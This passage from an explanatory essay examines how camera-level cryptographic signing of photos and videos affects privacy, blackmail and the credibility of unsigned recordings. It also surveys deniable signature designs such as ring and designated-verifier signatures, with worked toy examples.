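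The undeveloped negative is riskier than the developed image. A commenter on Schneier (2026), *Apple's Verified Photography System*, quoted Apple's warning that a picture shared before development may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer had zoomed in. According to Gregory, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos after development and erases it 30 days later. Under Apple's launch terms, users in the European Union can develop reference images but not capture them, which suggests that one device can develop a negative from another. A thief who copied a negative might therefore be able to develop it.

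Apple keeps a private record that links each picture's ID to the sensor that took it, so that it can revoke pictures from a faulty sensor. The record contains no images, but a government that already had a picture might still demand to know which phone took it. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers criticised the anonymity guarantee for depending on Apple's cloud.

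Unlike the Pixel, Samsung's Galaxy S25 at launch attached credentials only to pictures edited with AI, leaving ordinary photographs unsigned. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) criticised this for missing the original point of the system. But leaving ordinary photographs unsigned is the safer default for somebody whose private pictures have been stolen.

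Even if the off switch works perfectly, whoever holds the camera decides whether to use it. If Ben's partner had an iPhone, the partner could turn on Reference mode before photographing him.

### What happens to unsigned recordings

Suppose 1,000 genuine clips and 1,000 fakes are circulating, and forgers never manage to sign a fake. As more genuine clips carry signatures, unsigned clips become less believable.

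| Genuine clips with signatures | Unsigned genuine clips | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned clip is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 80% | 200 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 95% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |

If *s* is the share of genuine clips that still have their signatures when viewers see them, the chance is (1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*).

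At 95%, unsigned blackmail material has lost most of its force, and so has an honest witness's unsigned video. Outside evidence can make either one credible again. Ben's hotel bill was 20 times as likely to exist if the affair had happened as if it hadn't. Evidence that strong would raise the odds that an unsigned clip is genuine from 50:1,000 to 1,000:1,000, or a 50% probability. A former partner may know where to find such evidence, but a witness to a shelling may have to wait for a satellite picture.

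The usual compromise also has a problem that the table doesn't show. A missing signature is suspicious only if genuine recordings of the same kind normally have one. If 95% of genuine public speeches carry signatures and no private videos do, an unsigned speech is probably fake, but a missing signature on a bedroom video isn't evidence that the video is fake. Ben can still point out that anyone could have faked the video, just as he could have before anyone signed speeches.

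For the missing signature to help Ben, most private recordings would have to be signed too. Then 19 out of 20 genuine recordings that a blackmailer could steal would come with proof that they are real. He would benefit only if his were the one in 20 without a signature, or if something had removed its signature.

The witness does worse under the compromise, because people with newer phones would probably film and sign something like soldiers in a street. The witness can explain that an old phone can't sign recordings, but any forger can give the same explanation. The explanation helps only with someone who can check it, such as an editor who knows the witness.

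### Why the choice may not last

If signing makes people more believable, those who would rather not sign may come under pressure to do so. Economists call this unravelling. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. The best sellers provide proof, so buyers think less of those who don't. The best of the remaining sellers then have a reason to provide proof too, and this continues until only the worst sellers provide none.

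The same process could happen with recordings. Suppose an honest person gets 100 points from a signed clip, which is always believed, and as many points from an unsigned clip as its percentage chance of being genuine. Signing also brings trouble or lost privacy, and this burden varies from one honest person to another, evenly distributed between 0 and 100 points. People sign if the points they gain by signing exceed their burden, and everyone reconsiders after seeing what the others have done.

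| Round | Value of an unsigned clip | Gain from signing | Honest people who sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67% |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80% |

This continues until nearly everyone signs. Some people might lose 90 points by signing, perhaps because it could reveal where they live. Before anyone signed, their clips were worth 50 points. Once nearly everyone signs, they can sign and be left with 10, or refuse and get almost nothing. Either way they are much worse off, even though nobody has banned unsigned clips.

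The process can also stop early. If the burden of signing ranges from 0 to 200 points instead, only a quarter sign in the first round, and the share settles at about 29%. An unsigned clip then still has a 41% chance of being genuine. Full unravelling therefore requires the burden to be small for nearly everyone, including people in danger.

It also requires viewers to know that the sender could have signed, and to notice that they didn't. A missing signature often has an innocent explanation at present, because most older phones can't sign and many websites remove credentials. California's rules for large platforms should make removal by a website a less convincing explanation from January 2027.

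Google's labelling may make viewers pay more attention to missing credentials. Lynch and Hanna reject labelling only AI-made pictures, citing research that people then wrongly assume unlabelled pictures aren't AI-made. They want to sort media by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made. This is a sensible answer to the labelling problem, but it puts an honest witness's unsigned picture in the same category as a fake.

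Institutions can resist the pressure by refusing to hold a missing signature against anyone. Courts do something similar when they tell jurors not to treat a defendant's silence as evidence of guilt. A newsroom could adopt this rule and train its editors to follow it. Getting millions of viewers to follow it is much harder, though the public education that Young and colleagues call for might help.

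Unravelling could affect private life as well. Chesney and Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend", have described services that would record a person's whole day to provide an alibi against deepfakes. If many politicians used such a service, those who refused might look as if they had something to hide. The recordings would also be an attractive target for blackmailers.

#### Being forced to sign

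A signature shows that someone used a key, but not that they did so willingly. A violent partner could force Ana to record a signed confession. Sextortionists often demand more images from their victims, and they could insist on pictures with the credentials intact. An off switch doesn't protect victims from this, because the person threatening them can order them to turn signing on.

Elections face a similar problem. Voters in a secret ballot don't get a receipt showing how they voted, so they can't prove their vote to someone who has bribed or threatened them. By the same reasoning, the safest phone for Ana might be one that can't sign at all. But if she used it to film the threats, the video would be weaker evidence.

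### Signatures that convince only some people

Cryptographers have designed several signatures that try to keep some proof and some deniability.

| Design | Whom it convinces | Whom it leaves unsure | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated-verifier signature | The chosen recipient | Anyone the recipient shows it to | Rare, though chat apps such as Signal get a similar result with shared keys |
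| Ring signature | Everyone, that a member of a group signed | Everyone, about which member it was | Mainly cryptocurrency |
| Signature that expires into forgeability | People who check it before the deadline | People who first see it afterwards | A few mail servers that publish their old keys |
| Selective disclosure | Everyone, about the details shown | Everyone, about the details hidden | Mobile driving licences |

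#### One chosen recipient

Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo proposed designated-verifier signatures in 1996. Ana attaches to her message a proof that whoever made the proof has either her private key or Ben's. Ben knows he didn't make it, so Ana did, but a newspaper can't rule out that he did. This gives the same result as the message authentication code Ana and Ben used earlier, but they don't need to share a secret first, because Ana can use Ben's public key.

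The method suits a witness sending a video to a newsroom. The editor knows which source sent it, but a thief who later breaks into the newsroom can't prove that to anyone else. The witness would need to remove any camera credentials first, since anyone can verify those. The public would still have to trust the newsroom about where the video came from.

Specter and colleagues rule out designated-verifier signatures for email, because the sending server may not have the final recipient's key.

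The hardware that makes a camera's signatures trustworthy could also remove the deniability of a private message. The newspaper is unsure only because Ben could have forged the proof. If his key is in a security chip that can certify which program is using it, and that program never makes forgeries, Ben could show the newspaper that he couldn't have made the proof, so Ana must have.

#### One of a group

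Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman introduced ring signatures in 2001, using the example of a cabinet member who wants to leak a secret to a journalist. The journalist can confirm that a cabinet member signed the leak but not which one. The signer needs nothing from the other members except their public keys, so they don't have to agree or even know.

For example, in a ring of two people, Ana has the small RSA key from the earlier example, with modulus 33 and private exponent 7, and Ben has a key with modulus 55 and private exponent 27. Both have the public exponent 3, and the message's digest is 4. A valid signature is a pair of numbers, *a* and *b*, for which (*a*³ mod 33) + (*b*³ mod 55) leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33.

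1. Ana picks any number for Ben, say *b* = 2, which gives 2³ = 8.
2. She now needs 29 from her own half, because 29 + 8 = 37, which leaves 4.
3. She uses her private exponent to get *a* = 29⁷ mod 33 = 17. The signature is (17, 2).

The journalist calculates 17³ mod 33 = 29, adds 8 and gets the right remainder. But Ben could have made the same pair. He would have picked 17 for Ana, found that he needed 8 from his half, and computed 8²⁷ mod 55 = 2. Real schemes use a more complicated equation than a sum, and keys so large that someone with neither private key couldn't complete either half.

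With only Ana and Ben in the ring, the signature convinces Ben and nobody else, so it works as a designated-verifier signature. With a whole cabinet in the ring, each member has some deniability about who wrote the leak, but none about whether it came from the cabinet. The signature also makes suspects of the innocent members.

Apple's shared signature gives photographers similar anonymity, since any iPhone 18 Pro could have taken a given reference image. But Apple can use its private record to trace a picture to its sensor, whereas no one in a ring has a list of who signed what.

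#### Proof that expires

KeyForge and published DKIM keys let a recipient check an email on arrival but make its signature forgeable later. This would be difficult to do on a camera. The Pixel 10 keeps its signing keys in a chip designed to stop anyone extracting them, so the phone can't simply publish them. Even if it could, the timestamps that phones add would still prove that a photo was signed before the keys became public, as timestamps can for email.

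The expired certificates that Golaszewski and colleagues found don't make pictures deniable. The private key is still secret, so an expert can check the old signature and conclude that an outsider probably didn't forge it.

Expiry also suits email better than evidence of crimes. A mail server only needs a signature to identify the sender for a few minutes, but a war crimes court may need to verify footage of an attack ten years after somebody filmed it.

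#### Hiding some of the details

Selective disclosure lets a person reveal part of a signed record. Suppose Ben's camera records the time and location of a picture, along with the camera's model and serial number. It attaches a different random number to each of the four details, hashes each result and signs the list of hashes. To show the time and location, Ben gives a newspaper the signed list, those two details and their random numbers. The newspaper hashes each detail with its random number and checks that the results are on the list, without learning anything about the serial number.

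Without the random numbers, someone could guess the camera model by hashing the name of every model on sale and seeing which result matched. Mobile driving licences use the same method of hashing with random numbers to let a customer prove that they are over 18 without showing their address.

Selective disclosure wouldn't make the picture itself deniable, since the newspaper can still verify everything it sees.

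A phone could get closer to the original compromise by storing each signature separately from the picture, encrypted with a passphrase. The owner would attach the signature only when they wanted to prove something. A thief who copied the photo library would get unsigned pictures, unless they also forced the owner to reveal the passphrase. This would protect the pictures on Ben's phone, but not the ones on his former partner's phone.
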